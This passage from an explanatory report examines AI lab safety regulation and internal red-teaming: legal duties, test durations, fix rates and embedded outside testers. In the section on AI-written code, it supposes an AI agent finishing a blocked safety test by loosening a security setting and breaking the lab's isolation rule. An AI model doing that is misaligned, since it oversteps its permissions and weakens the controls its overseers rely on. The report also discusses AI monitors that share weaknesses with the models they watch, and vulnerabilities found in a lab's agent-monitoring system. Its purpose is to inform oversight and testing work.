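The fines are small compared with those for breaking data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company with a yearly revenue of $10 billion could be fined $400 million. SB 53 may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because they are less likely to violate a framework that promises little. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address its legal obligations. The company keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which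 in places goes beyond the law. It isn't obvious that California could fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

Developers also must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face incident because, according to KQED, the law covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI has since asked for the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

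The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Signatories therefore have less freedom than under SB 53 to decide what the framework covers.

The newest commitments come from an accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, which is voluntary like the 2023 commitments, companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

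Wang and colleagues could score only what companies chose to publish, so the biggest gap in the evidence is whether engineers ran the tests that a report describes. An outside auditor with access to test logs could check this. How much the accord achieves will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and whether they can publish what they find. The British accessibility auditors got results partly because they went back to check the repairs and a regulator could take legal action.

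All these rules apply to companies. Apart from the protection for employees who report dangers, they leave each lab to turn its obligations into tasks for engineers.

### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so an engineer's compliance increasingly depends on what an AI agent does. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to get a stalled safety test running overnight. The agent completes the test by loosening a security setting that was blocking it, which breaks the lab's isolation rule without the engineer ever deciding to break it.

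A company can't discipline an AI agent, or fulfil its own duties by sending the agent a policy to sign, so more of the responsibility falls on the people who train the agent and those who decide what it may access. Engineers still have to check the agent's work, but many reviewers overlook security problems even in code written by people.

Labs are also using AI for much of the checking. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. According to CyberScoop, METR has told Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An AI monitor doesn't get tired or face a release deadline, but it may share weaknesses with the model it monitors, particularly if both come from the same company.

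OpenAI normally requires employees who program with its Codex agent to use Auto-Review, a tool that flags risky actions for the employee to decide what to do about each one. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, only 13.6 percent of testers refused a plainly dangerous command.

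## Internal red-team requirements

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Labs use red-teaming to test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work.

### What the requirement asks for

The requirement "red-team the model before release" is so vague that an engineer could claim to have met it after an afternoon's work. A usable requirement specifies a scope, a testing period, a report, and someone obliged to act on the report. Suppose a lab is about to release a chatbot for teenagers. It could have five testers spend three weeks trying to get harmful dieting advice from the exact version it plans to release. They would report to the head of safety, who would have to get every serious failure fixed and retested before launch.

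*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposes questions for planning a red-team exercise. Several cover what happens afterwards, including who is responsible for fixes and how to tell whether they worked. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests adding deadlines, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, followed by retests. Labs may not follow these proposals.

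The wording of the scope affects what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that in simulations of automated red-teaming, different written instructions led to different attacks and exposed different harms. Instructions also made a large difference to human code reviewers.

Testers can also miss harms because of how they think about risk. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate sets of test prompts, and concluded that these practitioners tend to overlook who uses a model and in what setting. A report that lists no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point, particularly about testers with limited access or resources.

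### How labs organise the testing

According to Anthropic's public overview of its safety work, last updated in July 2026, the company uses internal and external red teams, tests new models before release, and runs bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and shares them with its board. The overview doesn't specify how long testers get or how quickly the company must fix what they find.

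The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) surveyed companies about some of these details. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai responded, though some skipped questions. All five said they had commissioned outside tests of their best public model before releasing it. The four that answered a question about versions said they had released the same version that went through the final safety tests, which matters because a late change can undo a safeguard.

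| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Longest continuous access for an outside tester before release | Over 2 weeks (one company), over 3 weeks (two), over 5 weeks (one) |
| Did outside tests finish before broad use inside the company? | Yes (one), partly (one), no (one) |
| Is there a written policy to notify authorities if tests find an unacceptable risk? | No (two), yes (one), only for models that need stricter safeguards (Anthropic) |

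Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. One company said in the survey that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use. The answers date from 2025, and OpenAI has since introduced a safety review before staff can use a new model.

Companies also differ in how freely outside testers can publish. OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before publishing pre-release results, and has the final say over what goes into its own safety reports. METR, one of its testers, published its findings on GPT-5 and noted that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the testers' findings. Z.ai lets testers publish without its approval once the model is out.

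None of the survey's six questions on outside testing covered whether the company fixed the faults that testers found. A company could give the best possible answer to all six and still release the model with none of those faults fixed.

### What happened to the findings

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots, including tests of models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six cases, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The companies proposed or applied remedies but gave few specifics, so it was often hard to tell whether they had dealt with the risks. Only three of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour.

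This doesn't prove that the companies ignored their testers. They may have fixed enough problems to make release reasonable. The six cases also came from public reports, and a company that cancels a model after bad results may never publish a report on it. More recently, OpenAI has delayed some models until they met its safety standards.

Another difficulty is that "red-teaming" is such a broad term that two labs could both truthfully report having red-teamed a model after doing very different work. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers, whose methods ranged from people questioning a model by hand to automatic searches for failures. In 69 of the papers, the researchers studied only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while in 19 they studied only harms that nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as leaking private data. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*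 (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models and neglect what cybersecurity specialists have learned over decades.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest accounts published by a company. It describes more than 80 operations up to October 2024. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This leaves repairs to people who know the product, but it separates responsibility for finding problems from responsibility for fixing them.

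Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report what share of the problems they found were fixed. Only one of their five case studies describes a repair. A video-processing service was using an outdated component with a security flaw, and its team updated the component and isolated it from the network. The other four cases concern the behaviour of AI models, such as how a chatbot responds to people in distress. Microsoft may have fixed those problems too, and the paper may not mention it because it is mainly about how to test. Microsoft alternated testing and repairs over several rounds for its Phi-3 models.

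A fix is harder to confirm in a model than in other software. Updating a software component removes a known flaw, but a model may give a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. Suppose that after a repair, a model still gives harmful advice in 1 percent of conversations about dieting. If testers try 100 independent conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If they see none, they might mark the problem as fixed, although the model would give harmful advice about 10,000 times in a million such conversations. A lab's fix rate would mean little unless the lab also explained how it retests.

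Interviews give a less flattering picture of how managers respond. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. In one project, testers found a serious flaw in the architecture of an AI weather prediction system, which the defending engineers could not repair. The testers' leaders were furious and ordered them to stop the attacks. Another tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win because it would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

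Most of these testers had little power. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Like the security champions without authority over the schedule, they could point out a problem but couldn't make anyone fix it. But more than half of the participants had less than a year of experience, and several were university researchers. Conditions at the leading American labs may also be quite different.

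### Fix rates outside the labs

Ordinary software companies have dealt with reports from outside attackers for much longer, for example through penetration tests, in which a company hires specialists to try to break into its systems. The development group Poller studied and Google's Chrome browser suggest that companies can respond fairly well to specific reports about their own products, but neither case includes the share of reported faults that remained unfixed.

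The most detailed recent count is of security flaws found by AI. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find such flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and tracks them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

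| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed 217 (4.3 percent) of the 5,083 distinct flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. The true share is probably higher. *Glasswing* (2026), from the small German trade site KIberblick, notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched, including those 217, which would be about 12 percent.

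Maintainers may also have had little time to deal with many of the reports, because 4,613 of the ledger's entries had appeared since 8 September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But the ledger already contained more than 2,000 unfixed flaws in September, and it gained only 15 fixes in the same period. Either maintainers were slow with the older reports too, or Anthropic was slow to record their fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in a striking result, but its basic counts match Anthropic's.

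Maintainers also have reason to distrust some of the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had finished assessing 25 of the published ones, and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. One project can't represent hundreds, but a maintainer with that experience may well put the next batch aside, as Google's engineers did with FindBugs warnings.

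Checking reports before sending them takes time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. KIberblick runs a much smaller service that checks every finding before reporting it, and says projects have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported. KIberblick is describing its own product and may have chosen easier projects. But Infer's high fix rate at Facebook also depended on developers getting reports they could act on.

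The ledger covers open-source software that other people maintain, often as volunteers, and Anthropic can't order them to fix anything. It doesn't measure how Anthropic handles flaws in its own models or systems, and it leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own products. A lab's red team reports flaws to paid colleagues who know the system, and the lab can postpone a release until they have fixed them. A lab should therefore fix a much higher share of ordinary security flaws. The comparison is less useful for flaws in a model's behaviour, because fixing them may require more training and can introduce new problems.

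To measure a lab's own response, outsiders would need to know how many serious findings its red team reported before a release, how many the lab fixed and retested in time, and who agreed to leave the rest unresolved.

### How long testers get

Red-teaming "competes for time and attention within product release cycles" (*PersonaTeaming*, 2026). In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, 11 participants described testing after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. When testers find a flaw that late, the manager may have to postpone the launch or accept the flaw.

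Testing periods may have become shorter, but the available figures don't prove it. In two of the six early cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, including GPT-4, red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release. In the 2025 survey, the longest continuous access that companies gave outside testers ranged from just over two weeks to more than five weeks. The first figure covers a whole testing programme and the second covers one outside group's unbroken access, so both could apply to the same company in the same year. Still, two weeks isn't long for an outside group to learn a system, test it and check the results. The Future of Life Institute recommended that xAI allow more testing before its next release than it had for Grok 4.

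Companies can save time by starting tests before the model is finished. OpenAI said in the survey that it gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates. Another company's testers delivered interim findings before launch and continued testing afterwards. Both arrangements give engineers earlier warning. However, a result from an early version may not hold for the final one, and findings after launch come too late to protect the first users. Microsoft has automated part of its testing to keep up with the number of new products, but Bullwinkel and colleagues say people must still set priorities and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

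A short deadline also affects which problems testers look for. In the early exercises, members of the public and paid online workers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. They tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Doubling the number of such testers might just produce more examples of the same harms.

### Testers from outside the product team

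Feffer and colleagues write that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its company wants to launch. An external team is more likely to recommend it but usually can't enforce it. Internal testers may also know the system too well. One participant told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

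A company can give its own specialists more independence from the product team. A lab could let the head of its red team block a release, as Facebook's security engineers can block a code change. The head of the red team would still work for the lab, though.

Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee independence either, since the lab may choose them, pay them and control what they publish. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that the companies' external reviews were far from independent.

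*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside testers should work inside the lab, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. Most outside testers can only send requests to a model, so they can't check whether the lab's monitoring works or whether anyone responds to its alerts. Regulators already place inspectors on site in industries such as nuclear power and banking.

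Labs have tried embedding outside researchers twice. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which suggests that a single outsider can find faults a lab has missed. That summer, people from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their experience shows that embedding outsiders may achieve little if the company limits their access.

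Labs have some legitimate objections to embedded testers. The testers may see trade secrets, their findings could expose the company to lawsuits, and helping them takes staff away from other work. Charnock and colleagues recommend supervision, vetting and prior agreement on what testers may publish. Testers who stay for months might also come to share the staff's assumptions, so a lab would probably need to rotate them.

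The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded testers. Charnock and colleagues want each lab to make a named senior employee accountable for responding to the findings, and to take serious unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body. The lab would publish which recommendations it plans to follow and report on its progress. The testers would publish their own report at least every three months, listing the recommendations the lab had not yet addressed. Outsiders could then count how many recommendations each lab had carried out and how long it took.
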